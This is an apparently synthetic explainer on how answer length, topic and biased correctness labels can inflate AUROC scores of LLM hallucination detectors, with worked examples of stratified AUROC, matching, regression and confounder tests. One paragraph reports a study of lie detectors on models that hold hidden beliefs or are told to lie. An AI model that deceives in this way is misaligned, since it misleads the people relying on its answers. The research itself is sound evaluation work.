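# Length, position, topic and answer format as spurious correlates in hallucination detectors

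## What does a hallucination detector measure, and what else could it pick up?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one from those probabilities. The resulting text is almost always fluent, but some of it is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. Such output is called a hallucination. A hallucination detector scores an answer, with higher scores for answers more likely to be hallucinations, so that a system can withhold a doubtful answer or look up the facts before responding.

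Hallucination detectors compute their scores from the model's output probabilities or internal activations. Both vary with the length of the answer, the position of a claim in the text, the topic of the question and the wording of the answer, as well as with errors. A detector can therefore score well on a test without detecting falsehood itself.

### False answers and unsupported answers

The definition above covers two kinds of failure. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) calls them factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input. One can occur without the other, since a summary can be faithful to an article that is wrong. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates a faithfulness hallucination with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved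 the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, which the model's summary says the regulator rejected. Its example of a factuality hallucination is a model stating that hunters wiped out the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885, when no such animal existed.

Some researchers use "hallucination" only for mismatches with the evidence a model should have used, and treat factual error separately. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, makes this distinction, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts it. Others include confidence in the definition. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said hallucination should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work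 had done so.

Even the narrower terms are used inconsistently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, so that asking again may well produce a different one. Kim and colleagues use the same word for errors that persist through every rewording of the question. A detector built for one kind of error could easily miss the other.

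### Scores from output probabilities

Write x for the prompt and y for an answer of L tokens. The probability of the whole answer is a product, each token's probability depending on the tokens before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_L | y₁ … y_L₋₁, x)

Negative sequence probability, the product of an answer's token probabilities with a minus sign in front, is one of the eight detectors that Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compare in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Each token's probability is below 1, so the product shrinks as the answer grows. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.35, and thirty give 0.04. The longer answer therefore looks far more doubtful, even though none of its tokens is less probable.

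Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × log p(y | x))

Both answers now score 1.11. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) interpret dividing by the length L as assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on length, and they doubt that this always holds. Where the right answer is typically short, as in trivia, a long answer may really be more uncertain, and dividing by length then discards some signal.

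A second approach samples several answers to the same question and measures how improbable or how varied they are. Length-normalised entropy takes M samples and averages their per-token log-probabilities:

LN-entropy = −(1/M) × the sum over samples s of (1/L_s) × log p(y_s | x)

This score goes up when the model has many ways of phrasing one answer, which is no sign of error. Semantic entropy is the remedy that Kuhn and colleagues proposed. A second model sorts the samples into clusters, putting two answers together when each implies the other in the context of the question. The method adds up the probabilities within each cluster c and takes the entropy over meanings:

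SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) × log p(c | x), summed over the clusters

Farquhar and colleagues use the capital of France as an example. If the samples are "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the first two removes the difference in wording and leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy falls to 0.33. Merging doesn't help when the model repeats an error. If every sample gives the same wrong city, semantic entropy is zero, and they say explicitly that the method does not cover such cases.

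### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer of its network computes a list of numbers for each token, usually several thousand of them. These are the activations, also called hidden states. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes such a list, h, and returns a probability that the answer is false. The standard version is logistic regression:

P(false | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

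To fit the detector, a researcher collects answers labeled true or false, runs each through the model, and stores h from one layer. The researcher then adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the output is high for the false answers and low for the true ones. Scoring a new answer then takes one weighted sum.

Detectors differ in their choice of h. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes a baseline that omits b and takes h from a single token position, either near the end of the answer or just before it begins. Activations from just before the answer can reflect only the question, so a probe that uses them must be predicting errors from the question alone. *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages the activations over all the answer's tokens and takes them from an observer model, which need not be the model that wrote the answer.

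The classifier is kept this simple because, as *Grounding Probes* argues, a linear probe recovers only what the activations already encode linearly, while a network with several layers could work out the answer itself. But fitting w picks out whatever separates the two sets of labelled answers, which may not be truth. Activations encode many other things, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, mention that researchers have decoded grammatical roles, plurals and the state of an Othello board from them.

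### How researchers build an evaluation

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using a procedure that is fairly representative of current practice. The researchers put each question to a model and store its answer, five more sampled answers, the token probabilities and the activations. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compares the answer with a reference and labels it correct, hallucinated or an abstention. Each detector then scores the same stored answers. Detectors that need training use 60% of each dataset for it, and a separate 20% is the test set.

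Other studies use prewritten statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used 6,084 sentences from Azaria and Mitchell. About half were false, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." Feeding a model prewritten text and recording its activations is known as teacher forcing. This method yields clean labels, but the false statements come from the dataset rather than from the model's own mistakes.

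The labelling step is called the correctness function. Santilli and colleagues group the common ones into word overlap with a reference answer, similarity between numerical encodings of the two texts, and judgement by another language model. ROUGE-L, a popular overlap measure, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital city of France is Paris", the fractions are 1 and 1/7 and the mean is 0.25. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) applies the usual cut-off of 0.3, so this correct answer would count as a hallucination. When answer length causes labelling errors like this one, a detector whose score also depends on length can appear more accurate than it is.

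Test designers must also decide how to count abstentions. Li and colleagues drop them, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations. The choice matters because detectors respond strongly to abstentions. Kim and colleagues averaged the scores of seven uncertainty-based detectors and got 0.61 for answers that admitted not knowing, 0.54 for errors that persisted under rewording, and 0.43 for errors that some rewording corrected. The detectors varied widely, so these gaps are rough. If a test counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, part of a detector's success may come from recognising that phrase.

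### AUROC on six answers

Most studies summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. To calculate it by hand, we compare every false answer with every true one. The six answers below and their perplexities are invented.

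| Question | Answer | Label | Perplexity | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia? | Canberra. | true | 1.1 | 1 |
| Author of *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot. | true | 1.2 | 2 |
| When did the Berlin Wall fall? | It came down in November 1989. | true | 1.5 | 6 |
| Painter of *The Night Watch*? | Johannes Vermeer painted it. | false | 1.3 | 4 |
| Chemical symbol for tungsten? | The symbol for tungsten is Tu, after its name. | false | 1.4 | 9 |
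| Longest river in France? | The longest river in France is the Seine, which flows through Paris. | false | 1.9 | 12 |

Three false and three true answers make nine pairs. With perplexity as the detector, the false answer about Vermeer scores 1.3, which is higher than the true answers about Canberra and George Eliot but lower than the one about the Berlin Wall. The false answer about tungsten also scores higher than two of the true answers, and the one about the Seine scores higher than all three. The false answer therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78.

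A detector that only counts words ranks the Vermeer answer above two of the three correct answers, and the tungsten and Seine answers above all three, for an AUROC of 8/9, or 0.89. That is higher than perplexity's AUROC, but the word counter's scores would stay the same if someone corrected the painter, the symbol and the river without changing the length of the sentences.

Length here is a nuisance variable, meaning a feature other than falsehood that a detector's score may track. Whether it is also a confounder depends on what made the wrong answers long. Comparing only answers of equal length would remove its contribution. The reason for a high score does not enter the calculation. The calculation also compares answers to different questions, such as the Vermeer and Canberra ones, so anything that distinguishes hard questions from easy ones can also win these comparisons. *The Illusion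 of Progress* reports that simple statistics of answer length rival or beat elaborate detectors, including semantic entropy, on common question sets.

An AUROC depends on which correct and incorrect answers are paired, so it describes a detector only on a particular test set, with a particular model and way of labelling answers. Farquhar and colleagues report 0.79 for semantic entropy, averaged over 30 combinations of task and model. Li and colleagues measured 0.63 for it on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Li and colleagues used different question sets, including multiple-choice ones, and half as many samples per question, so neither number describes how well semantic entropy performs in general.

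### Predicting errors and reading truth

Someone who reports a high AUROC may be claiming only that high scores predict errors on similar data. Or they may be making the stronger claim that the score depends on the falsehood itself or on some trace of it inside the model.

The word counter supports the predictive claim. If a chatbot's wrong answers tend to be longer, its operator can use length to decide which answers to check, and the reason for the correlation doesn't matter in practice while the data stay the same. But suppose the operator then tells the chatbot to reply in one word. The six answers become Canberra, Eliot, 1989, Vermeer, Tu and Seine. Every pair is a tie, a tie counts as half a win, and the AUROC drops to 0.5, although the same three answers are still wrong. Trained probes face a similar risk. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to final hidden states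 and found that it performed worse when the training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. A test on held-out answers from the *same* dataset, like that of Li and colleagues, would not reveal this, since anything that correlated with errors in the training portion would also correlate with them in the test portion.

Correlates threaten the claim that a detector reads truth even when nothing changes between training and use. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe learns to predict the label, and that many properties coincide with truth on any set that people can label cleanly, such as being true and free of negation, being commonly believed, or being what a textbook would assert. A probe that tracked one of these properties would be just as accurate on that set. They trained probes on plain statements and found that the probe on the model's last layer was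 right 83% of the time on a set of scientific facts, but only 41% of the time on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing.

Higher accuracy on the original data could not have ruled this out. Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper therefore sets four conditions for calling an internal pattern belief-like, and an AUROC is evidence only for the first, accuracy. The pattern should also be coherent across logically related statements and uniform across subject matter, and the model should use it to produce its output.

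The stronger claim has so far done poorly where researchers could check it against what a model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models whose hidden beliefs had been verified in their written reasoning. Every detector that used activations or token probabilities did much worse than it had on models that were simply told to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney attributes part of that to the verification, which favoured beliefs that are easy to read in the reasoning.

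## When is a nuisance variable a confounder, and how is it adjusted for?

Wrong answers can be longer than right ones for several reasons, and a table of lengths and labels can look the same whichever reason holds. But the reason determines what a researcher learns by comparing only answers of equal length. Epidemiologists call this adjustment. The researcher holds one variable, length, fixed while examining the relation between two others, the detector's score and the true-or-false label.

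### Why long answers may be wrong more often

Hard questions may lead a model both to write at length and to make mistakes. Dekkers and colleagues (2019), in *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, trace confounding to a common cause like this. Difficulty is the confounder, and it affects any score that depends on length by changing the length of the answer. Comparing answers of equal length removes this effect, and with it a spurious part of the detector's success. Difficulty may still affect scores in other ways, such as by lowering the probability of each token. Dekkers and colleagues add that the degree of confounding varies. They expect a lot when researchers compare deaths among vegetarians and meat-eaters, who differ in many other habits, but little in the link between smoking and lung cancer.

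The error may instead make the answer longer. A model that has named the wrong painter may go on to invent a patron and a date for him. Length is then a mediator, a step on the causal path from falsehood to the detector's score. Adjusting for it removes real signal, so the adjusted figure understates how well the detector finds errors, though it still shows whether falsehood affects the score by some other route.

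It can be hard to tell a confounder from a mediator, even with detailed data. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) models how the chance of a correct statement falls as an answer gets longer. The apparent effect of length grew by about 16% when the analysis did not control for whether earlier statements were correct, and the paper attributes the difference to confounding. But a longer text has more chances for an early mistake, which may then lead to others. To the extent that this happens, the correctness of earlier statements is a mediator, and the extra 16% is part of length's effect.

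A third possibility is that the labelling rule penalises length. ROUGE-L marked "The capital city of France is Paris" as false because the reference was one word long. Adjusting for length stops a detector from getting credit for ranking long answers above short ones, but it doesn't correct any labels. Some long, true answers are still labelled false, and a detector is penalised for correctly giving them low hallucination scores.

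Finally, the choice of which answers to keep can link a nuisance variable to correctness. Suppose a test begins with 100 short and 100 long answers, half of each false. The grader can reject a long answer after finding one plain error, but must check every claim to confirm one, and so gives up on 40 of the 50 true long answers, which are dropped. The remaining set has 50 false and 50 true short answers, and 50 false and 10 true long ones. Length alone now reaches an AUROC of 0.67, up from 0.50. Adjusting for length corrects this selection bias if the grader gave up at random. If the grader gave up mainly on obscure topics, the remaining true long answers are mostly about familiar ones, and a detector that responds to familiarity will still look better than it is after the adjustment.

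An experiment can separate some of these cases. For example, a researcher could insert an error near the start of an answer, let the model continue, and check whether it writes more than it does after a correct start.

### Pairs within and between strata

A stratum is a group of answers that share a value of the nuisance variable. The two answers in each pair that AUROC compares come either from the same stratum or from different ones. Pooled AUROC is therefore a weighted average:

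pooled AUROC = λ × A_within + (1 − λ) × A_between

Here λ is the fraction of pairs that lie within a stratum, and each A is the AUROC over pairs of that kind alone. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) uses this formula for repeated attempts at reasoning problems, with each problem as a stratum.

The 200 answers below are hypothetical. The last two columns are for a detector that flags 70% of false answers and 30% of true ones, regardless of length.

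| Stratum | False | True | False and flagged | True and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 80 | 14 | 24 |
| Long | 80 | 20 | 56 | 6 |

The first example is a score that depends only on length and is higher for long answers. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of a false answer and a true one. In 80 × 80 = 6,400 of them, the false answer is long and the true one is short, so the false answer scores higher. In 20 × 20 = 400, the false answer is short and the true one is long, so the false answer scores lower. The other 3,200 pairs lie within a stratum and are all ties. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. The AUROC within each stratum is 0.50 because every pair there is tied.

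No other score based on these two length groups can have a higher AUROC. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) gives the general formula for scores that are constant within groups and proves that ranking the groups by their proportion of positive examples yields the highest possible AUROC.

The flagging detector has an AUROC of 0.70 both within each stratum and pooled across strata. Pooled AUROC therefore ranks it below the length-only score, although only the flagging detector can tell a false answer from a true one of the same length. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooled AUROC can reverse rankings in this way and does not use it as a headline figure.

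The pooled ranking also depends on the mix of answers. If 40 of the short answers and 60 of the long ones were false, the length-only score's AUROC would drop to 0.60, below the flagging detector's. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) finds that a detector with the higher AUROC in every group can still have the lower AUROC on some mixtures of those groups. Such reversals occurred in its set of language-model answers, although they were sensitive to the labels and to score calibration.

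In real tests, between-stratum pairs can dominate the pooled AUROC. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examined several attempts by a model at each question and separated pairs of attempts at the same question from pairs at different questions. For one confidence score, the AUROC was 0.583 for same-question pairs and 0.801 for different-question pairs. The pooled AUROC was 0.799 because 99% of pairs joined different questions. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested a predictor that used the difficulty of each task but no information from the current run. Its AUROC was 0.945 when pooled and exactly 0.500 within tasks.

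A test that grades one answer per question, like that of Li and colleagues, has no pairs of answers to the same question. Researchers can group its answers by length or subject, but they can't use it to check whether a detector would rank a right answer above a wrong one for the same question.

### Stratified AUROC and its weights

Stratified AUROC keeps only the within-stratum comparisons. If A_k is the AUROC in stratum k, which has F_k false and T_k true answers, then

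stratified AUROC = Σ w_k × A_k

and the researcher has to choose the weights w_k. Weighting by pairs sets w_k = F_k T_k / Σ F_j T_j and gives A_within from the formula above. Weighting by cases sets w_k = F_k / Σ F_j, so that each stratum counts in proportion to its false answers. The choice makes no difference to the two detectors above, which do equally well on short and long answers. But a detector with 0.90 on short answers and 0.60 on long ones would get 0.75 with pair weights, because each stratum has 1,600 pairs. With case weights it would get 0.66, because 80 of the 100 false answers are long.

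Case weights come from the covariate-adjusted ROC curve in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006). An ROC curve plots the share of cases a test catches against its false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The adjusted curve uses a separate threshold for each value of the covariate (here, length), chosen to keep the false-alarm rate the same at every length. To calculate the area under it, a researcher takes each false answer, finds the fraction of true answers of the same length that score lower, and averages these fractions over all false answers.

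Adjustment can also raise a detector's AUROC. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, simulated a medical test that gave higher readings at one clinic than at another, for both sick and healthy people. When disease was equally common at both clinics, the pooled curve fell below the curve for either one. Similarly, if long and short answers were equally often false, a detector that adds a fixed amount to the score of every long answer would have a pooled curve below its curves for long and short answers separately.

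Adjustment can also make results from different datasets comparable. White and Rapsomaniki (2014), in *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, analysed 82 studies of heart disease and stroke. A risk score that included age appeared more accurate in studies with a wider spread of ages, but this pattern disappeared when they compared only people of the same age. Similarly, a length-dependent detector could appear more accurate on a hallucination test with a wider spread of answer lengths.

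Stratified AUROC is a poor guide to practical value because it excludes any contribution length makes to an operator's ranking. Janes and colleagues make a related point about their own measure, noting that no doctor has to pick out the sick person from a matched pair. They prefer to report the share of cases detected at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### Hospitals and scanners in chest X-rays

Radiology had a well-documented case of this problem before hallucination detection did. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both sets reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from both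 hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Ranking patients in the combined test set by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gave 0.861. At these pneumonia rates, about three quarters of the pairs of positive and negative images that AUROC compares in that set come from different hospitals.

A network trained to identify the hospital system was right on more than 99.9% of images from each of the two systems. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency-department images from its ward images without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so stratifying by hospital would still have left a confounder within the Mount Sinai stratum.

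To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on the joint test set and 0.732 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the joint score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score was 0.641. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia images, so its scores are rough, but the gain on the joint set clearly didn't carry over.

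Hospital wasn't a pure confounder either, because Mount Sinai used a looser labelling rule that counted an image as positive if the radiologist merely mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues also discuss collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube has learned a consequence of the diagnosis, so it might do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need treatment.

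### Matching

Matching adjusts for length through the choice of test answers. A researcher could keep all 20 short false and all 20 long true answers from the 200 invented ones, then draw 20 of the 80 short true and 20 of the 80 long false answers. Length is then unrelated to the label, and the length-only score falls to 0.50, but 120 answers are discarded.

*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched false and true answers within length bins for eight combinations of model and dataset. It then computed the AUROC of length alone in the matched data and got between 0.500 and 0.530. Readers need this result to know whether the bins were narrow enough.

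Researchers still need to stratify after matching. Janes and Pepe warn that an ordinary AUROC on matched data tends to be too low because, as in the two-clinic simulation, differences in score between lengths act as noise. Matched data are also unrepresentative of the original population. Huang (2016), in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, corrects this by weighting each example by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the invented set, each of the 20 short true answers drawn from 80 would count four times, as would each of the 20 long false ones, and the AUROC of the length-only score would return to 0.80.

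### Partial correlation and regressing length out

The flagging detector takes no account of length, yet it flags 62 of the 100 long answers and 38 of the 100 short ones, simply because more of the long ones are false. Its correlation with length is 0.24. Partial correlation removes the part that the label explains. For score S, length L and label Y,

r(S, L | Y) = [r(S, L) − r(S, Y) × r(L, Y)] / √[(1 − r(S, Y)²) × (1 − r(L, Y)²)]

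Here r(S, Y) is 0.4 and r(L, Y) is 0.6. Their product is 0.24, so the partial correlation is zero.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) applies this to a confidence score based on the first token of an answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the score's correlation with length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models, and between −0.02 and −0.04 after controlling for correctness. On TriviaQA, two of the three models still had a partial correlation of about −0.18, so some dependence on length remained. Neither result measures how well the score detects errors among answers of equal length, which would require correlating the score with the label while controlling for length.

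Regressing length out of the score, or residualisation, means fitting a regression that predicts the score from length, subtracting the prediction, and computing AUROC on what is left. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) did this for a score that sums log-probabilities over tokens and so grows with length. AUROC changed by 0.01 or less in almost all its single-answer results, but one fell from 0.88 to 0.81. The paper keeps the raw score in its main results, on the grounds that a difference in length is legitimate evidence about which model wrote a text.

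The result depends on which answers the researcher uses to fit the regression. A regression fitted to all 200 invented answers predicts an average flag of 0.38 for short answers and 0.62 for long ones. Subtracting these values lowers the flagging detector's pooled AUROC from 0.70 to 0.57, even though the detector never used length, because the regression counts part of the detector's response to errors as a response to length. A regression fitted to the true answers alone predicts 0.30 at both lengths and leaves the AUROC at 0.70. Janes and colleagues similarly fit their adjustment on healthy people only.

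### Added value over a nuisance-only baseline

Instead of removing length, a researcher can give it to a baseline classifier and measure how much the detector adds. For the 200 invented answers, length alone gives an AUROC of 0.80, and length combined with the flag gives 0.86. This gain of 0.06 is the improvement to a system that already uses length, while the stratified AUROC of 0.70, which is 0.20 above chance, describes the detector's performance among answers of equal length. Janes and Pepe note that either can be large while the other is small.

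In *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier that used only response length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the question type and the case category raised the AUROC to 0.858.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* points out that when each question has only one graded answer, the added-value comparison is the only one available for question difficulty. The baseline should then be the best available prediction from the question alone. The researcher should test both classifiers on data that was not used to fit them, because a classifier with more inputs nearly always looks better on the data used to fit it.

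### The partial confounder test

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) proposes a formal test of whether a model's output depends on a suspected confounder. The null hypothesis is that the output is independent of the confounder given the true label. If the model is a hallucination detector and the suspected confounder is answer length, this means that the detector's score is unrelated to length among false answers and also among true answers.

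An ordinary permutation test would shuffle the lengths at random and so destroy their relation to the labels as well. Spisak's conditional permutation preserves that relation:

1. Fit a model q(L | Y) of how length depends on the label.
2. Pick pairs of answers i and j at random, and swap their lengths with odds q(L_j | Y_i) × q(L_i | Y_j) to q(L_i | Y_i) × q(L_j | Y_j). A swap that gives each label an implausible length is therefore unlikely.
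3. Repeat until the lengths are well mixed, and produce many shuffled copies in this way (1,000 by default).
4. Measure how much of the variance in the score the real lengths explain, and do the same for each copy. The p-value is the fraction of copies that explain at least as much as the real lengths.

The test makes no assumption about how the detector's scores are distributed, but it needs a reasonable model of how length depends on the label. In simulations with 1,000 examples, when a confounder explained about 4% of the variance in the output, the test detected it at least 94% of the time. Rank-based partial correlation, a common alternative, gave too many false positives even when the data were only slightly non-normal or nonlinear.

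Spisak's companion test, the full confounder test, takes as its null hypothesis that the output is independent of the label given the confounder. With enough data, the partial test would reject its null hypothesis for the length-only score and the full test would not. The results would be reversed for the flagging detector. Both tests may reject for many real detectors, because these depend on length and also carry some signal beyond it. Spisak considers the full test less useful in practice, but it is the one that tests whether a detector does more than measure length.

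Neither test can determine the direction of causation. If errors make answers longer and the score depends on length, the partial test rejects its null hypothesis just as it would if length were a confounder. Negative controls, which look for an association where the supposed cause could have no effect, can supply some of the missing evidence.

### Where adjustment goes wrong

If strata are too coarse, some of the nuisance variable's influence remains within them. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* divides the answers in RAGTruth, a collection of responses written from supplied documents, into five length groups, but acknowledges that lengths still vary within each. RAGTruth also mixes different tasks, which length groups don't separate. For continuous variables, White and Rapsomaniki give more weight to pairs that nearly match on the variable instead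 of using fixed groups. Requiring a closer match reduces the bias but leaves fewer useful pairs, so the estimate becomes noisier.

Very narrow strata may contain only false answers or only true ones. These strata provide no true-false pairs and drop out of the calculation, so the result describes only the lengths at which both kinds of answer occur. In *HalluCXR*, 97.3% of the longest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, so a comparison at that length rests on very few clean responses. On another dataset, LongWiki, one model's answers could not be stratified by length because 99.45% of its valid answers reached the 256-token limit. Their recorded length was therefore nearly constant and was a poor indicator of how much the model would have written without the limit.

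Adjustment can also go wrong when the nuisance variable is poorly measured. Researchers can't observe difficulty directly, so they might estimate it from a model's success rate on the same question. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* describes a problem with this approach. Suppose a model gets six of ten attempts at a question right, and the researcher rates each attempt by the success rate of the other nine. A correct attempt gets 5/9 and an incorrect one 6/9. Used to predict success, this estimate ranks every wrong attempt above every right one, giving a within-question AUROC of zero, although the ratings differ only because each one leaves out the attempt's own result.

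Adjusting for every available variable is no safer. *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think* (Sinha and Raamana, 2025) found in simulations that adjusting for an inappropriate variable can increase bias, and that adjusting for a stand-in for the real confounder may not help. In some cases, even adjusting for a true confounder made the bias worse, because the bias from one variable can mask or amplify the bias from another.

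Adjusting for length can create a false association. Suppose answers are long either because the model rambled after an error or because the user asked for detail, and a detector's score rises only with requests for detail. Across all answers, the score is unrelated to error. Among long answers, those without a request for detail are more likely to contain an error, so errors are associated with lower scores. Holding length fixed has the same effect as selecting a biased sample of answers.

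## Can biased labels make a detector look better than it is?

Stratifying by length does not correct wrong labels. Labelling errors can lower a detector's AUROC by blurring the difference between true and false answers, but Santilli and colleagues showed that they can also raise it. This happens under mutual bias, when the labelling errors depend on a feature that also affects the detector's score. For example, if the correctness function wrongly rejects many long answers and the detector gives long answers high hallucination scores, the AUROC rises because the scores match the labelling errors. This can happen even if long answers are no more likely to be wrong than short ones.

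### Random errors and shared errors

Santilli and colleagues first consider labelling errors that are unrelated to the detector's score. Let A be the detector's AUROC under correct labels. Let p be the fraction of answers labelled true that really are true, and q the fraction of answers labelled false that really are false. The measured AUROC compares an answer labelled true with an answer labelled false, and there are three possibilities:

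- Both labels are right, with probability pq. The answer labelled false scores higher with probability A.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The answers have swapped places, so the one labelled false scores higher with probability 1 − A.
- One label is wrong. The two answers are then both true or both false, and the one labelled false scores higher half the time.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

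measured AUROC − 0.5 = (p + q − 1) × (A − 0.5)

The factor p + q − 1 depends only on the labels, so it shrinks every detector's distance from 0.5 in the same proportion and leaves a chance-level detector at 0.5. As long as p + q is above 1, the detectors keep their order, apart from sampling noise.

If the errors do depend on the score, the probabilities A, 1 − A and one half no longer apply. Suppose answers with low hallucination scores are more likely to be wrongly labelled true, and answers with high scores are more likely to be wrongly labelled false. All three probabilities then rise by amounts that differ between detectors, so the ranking of detectors can change. The measured AUROC is higher than it would be if the errors were just as common but unrelated to the score. Santilli and colleagues conclude that it also exceeds the true AUROC, which is slightly too strong, because the errors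 still pull the measured value towards 0.5 and a weak dependence on the score may not outweigh that pull.

The detector does not use the labels and the correctness function does not use the detector's score, so any dependence between the score and the label has to come from the question or the answer. Santilli and colleagues test length as a source of this dependence. They also suggest rare words as another possible source, since these can make a model less certain and reduce an answer's overlap with the reference.

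An invented example shows how large the effect can be. It has 100 short and 100 long answers, and half of each group is false. Length is therefore unrelated to truth, and a score that depends only on length has an AUROC of 0.50. The detector from the previous section that flags 70% of false answers and 30% of true ones, regardless of length, has an AUROC of 0.70. Two labellers each get 40 labels wrong. One makes ten mistakes in each of the four combinations of length and truth, while the other marks 40 of the 50 long true answers as false.

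| Labels | Length-only score | Flagging detector |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 40 errors, spread evenly | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 40 errors, all on long true answers | 0.74 | 0.64 |

With evenly spread errors, p and q are both 0.8, and the formula gives 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.62. With the length-related errors, 90 of the 140 answers labelled false are long, compared with 10 of the 60 labelled true. The length-only score now does better than the flagging detector, although it can't separate true answers from false ones and both labellers are right 80% of the time. A score that was higher for short answers would drop to 0.26. Stratifying by length, with pair weights, would return the length-only score to 0.50 and give the flagging detector 0.68, which is still below 0.70 because the 40 wrong labels remain.

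In parallel work, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) drew the same distinction in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* and measured how much a researcher could gain by exploiting it. For each detector, they picked the correctness function that made it look best. The share of question-answering tests in which perplexity finished in the top three rose to 44%, from 12.5% when they averaged over several model judges. For a simple count of the answer's length, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

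### Length-only scores under different labels

Santilli and colleagues checked whether mutual bias affects real tests by keeping the answers and detectors fixed and changing only the labels. Four models of about 7 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, following instructions to write one brief but complete sentence. The researchers scored the answers with eight detectors and labelled them with seven correctness functions. They also scored each answer by its length in tokens and in characters.

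The ranking of the detectors changed with the labels. The two length counts were competitive with the real detectors when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when the labels came from model judges. Random labelling errors would not have reordered the methods like this. A detector that gave full sentences high scores benefited because ROUGE-L penalizes length.

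The recall version of ROUGE-L divides the number of shared words by the length of the reference alone. It doesn't penalise long answers, but a model could pass by listing several candidates, one of them right. Santilli and colleagues found that model judges agreed with people better than ROUGE-L recall did.

The result would mean less if model judges had the opposite bias. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists verbosity bias as one of their known faults, and a judge too lenient with long answers would lower a length-only score. Santilli and colleagues' human study provides a check. They randomly selected 450 questions from three of the datasets, and four people rated whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The two model judges agreed most closely with the raters, and the judges' verdicts showed no clear trend with length.

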